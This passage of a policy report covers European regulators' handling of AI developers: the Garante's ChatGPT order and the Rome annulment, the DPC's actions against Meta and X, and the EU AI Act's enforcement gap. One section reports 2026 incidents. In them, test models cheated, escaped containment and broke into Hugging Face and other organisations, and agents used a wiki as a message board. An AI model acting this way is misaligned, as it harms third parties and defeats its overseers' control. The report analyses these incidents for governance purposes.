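| 30 April 2023 (seven measures) | Publish a notice explaining how it trains on personal data, and show it to Italian users before they sign up; let people object to that training, and correct or erase false statements about them; stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training; ask Italian users their age and turn away minors |
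| 15 May 2023 | Run an information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet |
| 31 May 2023 | Submit a plan for verifying ages, to start by 30 September |

OpenAI could rely on users' consent or on "legitimate interest" instead of the contract. A company relying on legitimate interest does not need to ask people first, but it must show that their rights do not outweigh its interest, and they can object.

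ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, 17 days after the Garante set its terms. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that OpenAI also offered an objection form to people across the EU, so the Italian order changed the product well beyond Italy. All nine measures were legally binding, but the threat of keeping a product off the market only works for what a firm must do before it comes back. The information campaign was due after ChatGPT had returned, and the Garante later found that OpenAI had never run it.

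### The fine and the Rome judgment

The Garante opened sanction proceedings in January 2024 and fined OpenAI €15 million that November. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 data breach to it, had not identified a legal basis before training its models, had given people too little information and had no system for checking users' ages. It also counted the missing campaign as a violation and ordered a new six-month one. A court suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), Rome's civil court, annulled the whole decision without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law.

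The court objected that the Garante was no longer the right authority. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act against it. It then created an Irish subsidiary, which Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) formally recognised on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Italian proceedings began. From that date, the GDPR's one-stop shop made the DPC the lead authority. The Garante had referred the breaches it considered ongoing to the DPC and kept those it considered finished.

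The GDPR does not say what happens to a case when the company gains an EU establishment halfway through. The judge relied on a non-binding 2019 EDPB opinion, which states that a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless the first one has already reached a final decision, and she overturned the €15 million penalty on that basis. The opinion describes its questions as "mainly" about continuing breaches. The Garante read this as excluding finished breaches, but the judge took "mainly" to mean that they could be included. She added that competence should not depend on a disputed point about the breach itself, and noted that other authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

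Lawyers disagree about what happens next. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) presumes that the DPC will take up the alleged breaches. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article on the European Law Blog, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had any establishment there, in which case no authority can. Its example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer with no EU establishment that a dozen authorities are investigating. By the Rome court's reasoning, DeepSeek could defeat all of those cases by opening an office in the EU. This would take time, since OpenAI founded its Irish company almost eleven months before the DPC recognised it. But the Garante took 19 months to move from its emergency order to its fine, so developers still have an incentive to try this, which the judge did not address.

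Under the judgment, a national authority can still take urgent provisional measures despite the one-stop shop, although the GDPR limits them to three months. The Garante can still fine companies that have no EU establishment. In July 2026 it fined the American operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, €158,000, partly over its protection of minors (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*).

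### Meta pauses at the DPC's request

In March 2024, Meta told the DPC, already its lead authority, that it planned to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in the EU. It relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. According to *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way* (Fratta, 2024), Meta had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails since 22 May, with a link to an objection form.

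heise online's *Meta cancels AI training with data under GDPR for the time being* reports that the DPC at first wanted to approve the plan and changed its mind after protests. On 6 June the campaign group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries (Harte (2024), in *NOYB lodges 11 EU Complaints About How Personal Data will be Used*). Meta paused on 14 June, less than two weeks before its new policy was due to take effect.

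Nobody had compelled Meta to pause its AI training plans. Fratta called the DPC's intervention a "request" and said Meta was disappointed by it, while the DPC (2024) welcomed "the decision by Meta". Britain's regulator, the ICO, had made a similar request, according to its *Statement in response to Meta's plans to train generative AI* (2024). But Meta had recent experience of what could follow a refusal, because the previous autumn the EDPB had used an urgent procedure to stop it relying on contract or legitimate interest for personalised advertising. Meta also held back its AI assistant from Europe, arguing that without local data it could offer only a "second-rate experience".

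Meta began training on 27 May 2025, after a pause of more than eleven months. The DPC (2025) says its engagement led to a simpler objection form available inside the apps, longer notice, filters on the training data and the model's output, and updated risk assessments. The DPC also required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well these safeguards were working.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) won better safeguards, but the main features of Meta's plan survived. Meta still trained on adults' public posts, relied on legitimate interest and left it to users to object. It also widened the data to include people's questions to its AI assistant, which the 2024 plan had left for later. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore too generous to the regulator in concluding that the new conditions "bore little resemblance" to Meta's first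 proposal. A court in Cologne refused a consumer group's request to block the training four days before it started.

### X refuses, and the DPC goes to court

X, formerly Twitter, began using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok on 7 May 2024. At first, users could object only by making their accounts private or contacting the company. X added a dedicated opt-out in mid-July, but a technical mistake delayed it for some users. According to Echo Live's *Twitter agrees to temporarily stop processing European user data*, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told the Irish High Court that X had refused its requests to stop using the posts and to postpone the next version of Grok.

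The DPC then used section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018 for the first time. The section allows it to ask the High Court to suspend, restrict or prohibit the use of personal data when people's rights need urgent protection. The DPC (2024) said no lead authority had done this before. X called the orders sought "draconian", said it had trained on less than 0.001 per cent of European users' public posts, and asked for time to prepare its reply. Ms Justice Leonie Reynolds was reluctant to agree unless X first promised to protect users. On 8 August X undertook to stop using the data by 10.30 the next morning.

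The judge never had to issue an order, but a company that breaks an undertaking to a court risks punishment for contempt. Meta could have ended its pause at any time without that risk. On 4 September X made its undertaking permanent. The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024) reports that the undertaking covered posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, which X's lawyer said the company had already deleted.

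Within days, the DPC obtained what its earlier requests had failed to secure. In return, it gave up the chance of a ruling on whether X had broken the GDPR. The undertaking covered only about twelve weeks of posts, and its reported terms did not address models already trained on them. In April 2025 the DPC opened a formal inquiry into X's use of posts to train Grok.

### Shared questions and a shared opinion

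The EDPB set up a ChatGPT taskforce in April 2023, two weeks after the Italian order, because authorities in Spain, France, Poland and Germany were opening their own investigations and no lead authority existed. Its members wrote a common questionnaire so that OpenAI would face the same questions about its legal basis, accuracy and notices in each country. On 23 May 2024 the taskforce published the questionnaire with a report that offered only "preliminary views" (William Fry's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*). The taskforce had no power to decide cases. By March 2026 only Italy's authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

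The second tool dealt with the law itself. On the day X's case ended, the DPC asked the EDPB for an opinion on AI models, using a GDPR procedure for questions that affect all authorities. The EDPB answered in December 2024 on three points:

- A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous, and so falls outside the GDPR, only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it or obtain it through ordinary questions.
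- A developer can rely on legitimate interest if the interest is lawful, the data is necessary for it, and people's rights do not outweigh it. Whether people could reasonably expect the use of their data matters here.
- If a developer trained a model unlawfully, this can make later uses of it unlawful too, unless the model is truly anonymous.

The EDPB's opinion set general criteria and did not assess any company, but Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) claimed that it had "affirmed that our original approach met our legal obligations". The opinion gave Meta a legal route to training and left the DPC to judge whether Meta had followed it.

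### The charge of unpredictability

In September 2024 Meta, Ericsson, Spotify and other companies complained in an open letter that European regulatory decisions had become "fragmented and unpredictable". They blamed data protection authorities for uncertainty about which data developers could use. Meta said that it had kept regulators informed since March and followed their feedback, and that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data. X called the court action by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) "unwarranted, overbroad" and said it "singles out X" (Clark (2024), in *X criticizes 'unwarranted' AI model order by Irish data regulator*).

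The DPC replied that it had asked for the EDPB opinion to make enforcement the same everywhere. In *Data Protection Commission welcomes conclusion of proceedings* (DPC, 2024), Commissioner Dale Sunderland said he hoped for "proactive, effective and consistent Europe-wide regulation". The DPC also says it tries to treat every developer alike.

The companies are right that the opinion came late, more than two years after ChatGPT's launch and six months after Meta's pause. Meta was poorly rewarded for consulting its regulator first, since it lost eleven months, while OpenAI launched first and owes no fine after the Rome judgment. The complaint about fragmentation is weaker. OpenAI faced many authorities at once because it had launched without an EU establishment, whereas Meta and X each had a single lead authority.

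Overlapping laws now also draw complaints. In April 2026 Meta told the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU institutions' own use of data, that it supported simpler digital rules. It also objected to the EDPB's guidelines on how the GDPR applies alongside the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms (EDPS (2026)).

### Grok again, under a platform law

The Commission turned to the Digital Services Act when users generated large numbers of nude images of women and children with Grok. It could not yet fine anyone under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, but under the Digital Services Act it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Articles 34 and 35 of that act require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance*).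 On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had met these requirements when it added Grok's functions in the EU (European Commission, 2026, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*). It is also examining whether X submitted a risk assessment before the rollout (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*).

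A duty to assess risks before release is closer to AI safety than anything the Garante or the DPC could demand. But X has this duty because it runs a very large platform, so a developer that sells the same model directly to businesses does not have it.

### Dangerous capabilities

None of the Garante's nine measures concerned what ChatGPT might help a user do, or whether OpenAI could keep control of a more capable successor. The GDPR gave the Garante no basis for asking about either. If tests showed that a model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, a data protection authority could stop the training for unlawful use of personal data, but it would have to let the company resume once it had fixed the data problem, however dangerous the model remained. The GDPR does require companies to assess high risks to people's "rights and freedoms", which covers more than privacy,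 but only where those risks arise from the use of personal data.

The authorities' leverage also depended on what each firm wanted from Europe. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back, and Meta wanted to use Europeans' posts. DeepSeek did not engage with the Garante's demands, and the Italian ban on its service was still in place in March 2026. Such a ban protects Italians' data but does not stop the developer from building more capable models elsewhere.

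## The EU AI Act: a year of duties without enforcement powers, and what followed

The AI Act covers dangers that data protection law leaves out. A company that builds one of the most capable models must look for and reduce risks of large-scale harm, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon or acting outside human control. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these companies across the EU, so a developer can't change its regulator by moving to another member state. But for the first year of these duties, the AI Office had no power to make a company answer its questions.

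### The dates

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions apply in stages over several years. An amending regulation of July 2026 changed some of the application dates, which are now as follows.

| From | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; most transparency rules, such as labelling deepfakes |
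| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, or child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices (originally 2 August 2027) |

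Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, must also notify the Commission, test the models, assess and mitigate their risks, secure them against attack, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

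Under the article that sets the Act's start dates, these duties took effect in August 2025, but the fines were delayed for a year. The Commission's powers to demand information and test models were also delayed. Legislators had not yet given the Commission the means to enforce the duties, whereas the CNIL chose to be lenient during its cookie grace period.

### Supervision by agreement

The duties are broad, so the Act provides for a code of practice that spells out how to meet them. Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the duties began. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, while other companies must show it in their own way. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph,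 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

The Commission promised leniency to AI developers that signed the Code. If a signatory did not carry out every commitment immediately, the AI Office would regard it as acting in good faith during the first year and would not accuse it of breaking the Act. From 2 August 2026 the Commission would enforce the duties in full. The CNIL offered similar leniency in 2018, but the Commission's promise had a clearer end date and a weaker condition, since developers qualified simply by signing. The Commission also gave up little by making the promise, because it could not have fined anyone in that year.

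On 18 July 2025 the Commission added guidelines on which companies count as providers and how it would supervise them. Christoph notes that under the guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other providers can expect more information requests and will have to give more detail.

Most of the supervision took place in private meetings. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls these "technical compliance dialogues", the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Companies sent information and discussed with officials how to better assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission promises in the same document that the dialogues will continue, and perhaps intensify, now that the AI Office has its enforcement powers, which it would use where dialogue is not enough.

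The Commission has not published what any company changed as a result of the dialogues, so outsiders have to judge them from other evidence, which is mixed at best. In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish a summary of training data began, Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* described disclosures by several major developers as slow and vague. Some companies had still not met this duty when the Commission gained its enforcement powers, even though it is among the easiest in the Act to check.

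Access to models was harder to get. Anthropic had at first kept its Mythos model from general release, and European officials wanted to examine it. In late May 2026 they planned a visit to San Francisco to ask for more information and for access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). The Next Web reports that Anthropic agreed in June, after the EU had sought access for months. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in a reply quoted by Agence Europe that such requests would become mandatory in August. The approaching date may have helped persuade Anthropic, though the company has its own reasons to want European agencies to study a model with strong hacking skills.

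*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that, while the Commission lacked enforcement powers, it would rely on alerts from a panel of independent scientists, who could warn the AI Office about a dangerous model. But the Commission appointed the panel's 60 members only in June 2026, ten months into the twelve-month gap (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

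### The powers since August 2026

Four articles of the Act contain the Commission's main powers over providers of general-purpose models.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 91 | Demand documents and information | When it needs them to check compliance |
| 92 | Test a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
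| 93 | Require a provider to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For risk reduction, after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| 101 | Fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | When a breach is intentional or negligent |

The AI Office can choose whether to open a "structured dialogue" with the company before each demand for information, access to a model or corrective measures. Officials can use the dialogue to learn about the company's internal tests and safeguards, which helps them ask for the right things. Before the Commission orders measures, the company can offer commitments to deal with a systemic risk. The Commission can then make those commitments binding, unlike promises made in a technical compliance dialogue, and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

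Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation without a finding that they broke the rules. A similar settlement under the AI Act would leave no ruling on what the law requires, as happened in the Irish case against X. Such rulings matter more for the AI Act than for most laws because nobody has yet tested its terms in court. Christoph also warns that developers would learn from vague commitments that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation.

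A company can be fined for failing to cooperate with regulators, even if its models are safe. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation is punishable in itself. Christoph puts the maximum fine for these failures at 1 per cent of turnover or €7.5 million, but Article 101 lists them with the other breaches under the higher 3 per cent limit.

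The law firm Orrick (2024) pointed out that under the original Act the Commission could not directly interview people or carry out inspections when it supervised models, although it could do both under the EU's laws on digital platforms. The July 2026 amendments narrow this gap. They make the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, and let it inspect premises in those cases. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the Commission can impose periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover while a breach continues.

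The Commission also needed rules of procedure for evaluating models and conducting cases that may end in a fine. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation that sets out these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect.

### The incidents of 2026

By then the AI Office already had several serious incidents to examine. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's computers during a test. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how two models, trying to cheat on the test, escaped a secure test environment, used an unknown flaw in third-party software to reach the internet, and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. On 31 July Anthropic announced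 that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reports that the Commission was already talking to both companies that day.

In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission acknowledged that the company had filed an incident report about it. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, declined to say when the report had arrived (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Researchers then described an attack in May by OpenAI's agents on RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The Commission admitted that OpenAI had never filed the required report on that incident (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). A few days later, Google disclosed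 that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

The RubyGems case is the clearest evidence against relying on dialogue alone. OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model. It was in regular contact with the AI Office throughout. Yet officials and the public learned of the attack four months later, from outside researchers.

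Any breaches connected with the attack on RubyGems and the break-ins at Hugging Face and by Anthropic's models will also be hard to punish. These incidents all happened before 2 August 2026, while the duties applied but the fines did not, and EU law does not let an authority impose a penalty that did not exist at the time of the breach. OpenAI could add that it had signed the Code and relied on the promise of good faith. The Commission would probably have to base a fine on something that continued after 2 August, such as a missing report or an uncorrected method of risk assessment, or on a misleading answer to a formal request. The year without powers therefore still protects companies after it ends, because it shields what they did during it.

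### Who received the first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Borak reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026), that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests. The Commission confirmed the figure on 1 September and called the requests a preliminary step before any formal investigation (*EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, The Star, 2026).

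Regnier told reporters that there were two strands, one on the safety and security of the most advanced models and the other on copyright and transparency. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. In October Virkkunen said the safety questions covered security (including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of), testing by outsiders, and how companies monitor the use of their models (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

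The AI Office titled the requests "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request but may not answer falsely. Article 91 of the AI Act has no such category and obliges the provider to supply what the Commission asks for.

Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the 30. The Commission published no list, and Virkkunen named no company when she spoke to Euractiv about the requests (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Zhang Ying, writing on the Chinese site Huxiu in early September, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as recipients but gives no source. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Virkkunen said some providers were left out because the Commission had been in close dialogue with them. Cornelißen, citing Agence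 Europe, writes that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the AI Office. At the 11 September briefing, the Commission said it was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not say whether either had received a formal request.

On 9 October, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Five days later, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that both had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office had judged insufficient. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* has since confirmed the requests. Officials asked about every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether each had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. The scientific panel contributed questions.

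The AI Office most likely held off on sending formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in August because they were cooperating, then sent them when the companies' answers fell short. Virkkunen's remark in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world seems to contradict this, since the two companies are the obvious examples. But more than 30 companies had received a request, and several others build advanced models, so she may have been referring to those.

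If that sequence is right, the AI Office made a poor choice in August. Rewarding cooperation was reasonable, and the guidelines had promised to do so, but a false or incomplete answer is punishable only if the request was formal. Officials most needed reliable answers from the two companies whose models were known to have broken into other organisations. For two months, those companies' answers may have carried less legal risk than a small developer's reply about its copyright policy. The AI Office could have kept the dialogue going and sent a formal request on the same day. The informal exchanges still had some use, since officials who have read a company's account can ask better questions about what it leaves out.

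### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Commission can act on these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development of AI before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity" and that its drafters never foresaw agents escaping from a test. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a product reaches the market.

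An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the Hugging Face break-in affected customers in the EU. The Commission gave Soares a broader answer, saying that providers of advanced models must manage systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with the first large training run.

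The comparison with a virus fits the Act's text badly. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for distribution or use, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by letting its agents break in. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which does not cover an accidental escape.

The lifecycle argument is stronger. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. The 2025 guidelines treat every later version a provider builds from the same large training run as the same model. On that reading, a company that already sells a model cannot exempt a new version from the Act by calling it a test. This matches how developers work, since they mostly improve existing models rather than train from scratch.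 Zhang criticises the Act's definitions for assuming a finished product.

The Commission's case depends largely on which models escaped. Stan reports that the models in the Hugging Face break-in included Sol, which she calls OpenAI's flagship. Zhang describes it as an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and Euronews treats both companies' incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market. The Commission has a good case if the escaped models shared a training run with one that Europeans could already use. Otherwise, it has to argue that the duties apply to a model that may never become a product. The formal requests should establish the facts, but the guidelines don't bind any court, and only the Court of Justice can settle the legal question.

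Even if the Commission won the argument about the lifecycle, its remedies would be awkward. It can order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market, but that does nothing about a model that was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also reply that it has shut the model down and now uses another. He suggests that regulators spell out which safeguards they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company has fixed the problem. Such an order would address the conduct that caused the harm, but the Commission would have to win the lifecycle argument before it could impose one on a test model in California.

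The unnamed official's position also has a drawback. If the Commission acts only once an escaped model has affected the EU, it gives up the chance to check a developer's containment beforehand. Its August questions about test environments suggest that it doesn't want to be limited in this way.

### Staff, and the decision ahead

The AI Office has few people for this work. In the months before the Office's powers began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Stan counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, slightly more than the number of companies that received the August requests. Fortune reported that the Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

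Other bodies fill part of the gap. The EU's cybersecurity agency has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, according to Cornelißen. The Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, and opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on others' models (European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). Whistleblowers could be especially valuable in incidents like RubyGems, because a company's staff learn about them long before officials do. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares that the AI Office has the legal tools but needs more political backing, money and expertise.

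Political backing may be the scarcer of these. After the Commission fined Google about $1 billion in July under its digital competition rules, Donald Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs, The Next Web reported. The leading AI developers are American, so any fine under the AI Act would risk the same response.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which it could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the answers. One possible ground for an investigation is that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. An investigation on that ground would immediately raise the dispute about testing.

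Regnier said in September that the Act was "fully enforced". By then the Commission had used only the mildest of its four main powers, and it has not yet announced using any other. It has still moved faster than most data protection authorities did. If it opens a case in January, it will have done so about six months after OpenAI's disclosure, whereas Ireland took more than four years to decide the first complaints against Meta. But opening a case is much easier than deciding one, and the Commission has not yet shown how quickly it can reach a decision.

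### The high-risk rules: a postponement six days before the deadline

The rules for high-risk AI apply to systems whose mistakes can seriously harm people, such as software that selects job applicants, grades students or decides on credit. National authorities enforce most of these rules. The rules do not cover general-purpose models as such, so they matter to frontier AI developers mainly when those companies sell finished products for these uses.

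A provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works and have its compliance assessed before selling it. The Act states these requirements in general terms and leaves the detail to technical standards written by the European standards bodies. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to meet the corresponding part of the law. In 2023 the Commission asked for the standards by April 2025, but the standards bodies did not finish in time.

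The Commission also missed the Act's deadline of 2 February 2026 for publishing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, as FoxxeLabs' *Ireland to Host International AI Summit* notes. At the end of July, the Commission's announcement about enforcement still listed the guidelines as a draft. A company could therefore have reached the original compliance deadline without final guidance on whether the rules covered its product.

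On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply six or twelve months after it confirmed that the missing standards and other support were available, with fixed dates as a backstop. Parliament and Council rejected the conditional start and kept only the fixed dates, December 2027 and August 2028, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. This gave companies certainty, but the rules can no longer start earlier if the standards are ready sooner.

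The legal date remained 2 August 2026, however, until the new regulation took effect. Negotiators reached a provisional deal in May and hoped to adopt it before that date (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the rules would have applied. Legislators had agreed the MiFID II delay half a year ahead.

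A small company selling software for ranking job applicants, for example, had to decide in February 2026 whether to spend money on documentation and an assessment by August, with no standards or guidelines to follow. It might have to redo the work once the standards appeared, but if it waited and the negotiations failed, it would be selling an unlawful product in August. A large company could afford to prepare for both outcomes, but a small one had to guess, and those that prepared paid for work their competitors could put off for sixteen months.

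No authority could remove this uncertainty. The AI Act has no equivalent of the EU financial agencies' no-action power, so the Commission could not formally advise national authorities to hold back. Many governments had also missed the August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities, and in its July 2026 announcement the Commission was still reminding member states to designate them and give them enough resources. The existing authorities had little reason to promise leniency under a law that might soon change. Ireland was one of the countries that had moved early. Law Society of Ireland's *Box-tickers will find AI Office regime ‘challenging’* (2026) reports a warning, at a public panel on supervision in Dublin in May, to companies that treat compliance as a formality. This is closer to the British data protection regulator's refusal of a grace period in 2017 than to ESMA's relief for brokers.

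By moving the date, legislators also gave companies sixteen more months to release high-risk systems that may never have to meet the rules. A system on the market before the rules apply is exempt until its maker significantly changes its design, except that systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Cuatrecasas explains that under the new regulation, lawfully selling one unit before the date also exempts later units of the same type. The applicant-ranking company now has a reason to release its product before December 2027 and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it fairer.

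Legislators did not delay the duties on general-purpose models or most transparency rules. They gave providers of AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content, two months less than the Commission had proposed.

### South Korea: a law in force, with fines on hold

South Korea responded to a similar problem by holding back on enforcement. Its framework law on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. The law requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, adds duties for systems that can seriously affect people's lives or rights, and sets safety requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. As the law came into force, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year. During that time it would advise companies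 and investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious violations of rights.

The ministry gave up little by granting the grace period. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is too little to trouble a frontier AI developer. According to the ministry, no model had reached the computing threshold when the law took effect, so the grace period mostly benefited Korean start-ups worried about the labelling rules. By saying "at least", the ministry also left the end date open, as the FDA did with e-cigarettes.

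The Korean approach still has an advantage over the EU's. The ministry kept its powers and chose not to use them, so it could change course if something went badly wrong. EU legislators wrote the Commission's year without powers into the Act, so only new legislation could have ended it before August 2026. When OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems that May, the Commission could not have demanded any documents. Legislators could have kept the year free of fines while giving the AI Office the power to demand information from the first day. Companies would have had the same time to adjust, and OpenAI would have had to answer the AI Office's questions in the spring.

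## The United Kingdom: testing AI models by agreement while a bill waits

Britain has no AI Act, and its government relies mainly on developers' voluntary cooperation to learn what the most capable models can do. The governing Labour Party's 2024 manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*).

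### A law promised since 2024

In July 2024 the King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for new laws, repeated the promise in softer words, but none of the bills listed with the speech was meant to fulfil it. In November Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a law making companies' voluntary testing agreements binding would come within a year. Ministers also told a committee of MPs that they would shortly consult on binding rules and would put the government's testing body on a statutory footing, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*.

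No consultation followed in 2025. In February, the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, partly to stay aligned with the new Trump administration. In June, it reported that they now wanted a wider bill that would also cover copyright. When an MP asked in July whether the testing body would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), a minister, replied in a written answer titled *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. This did not answer the question, because the promised law was about a few developers and their models. Lloyd (2025) repeated this position in October in a second answer, also titled *AI Security Institute*.

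Ministers changed their tone after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. In September a government spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework would always be enough (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go.

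On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, came out against a law on frontier AI. He said that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty and that no country could pass such a law alone (Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Nearly two and a half years after the King's Speech, the government has not published a bill.

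### Existing regulators and five principles

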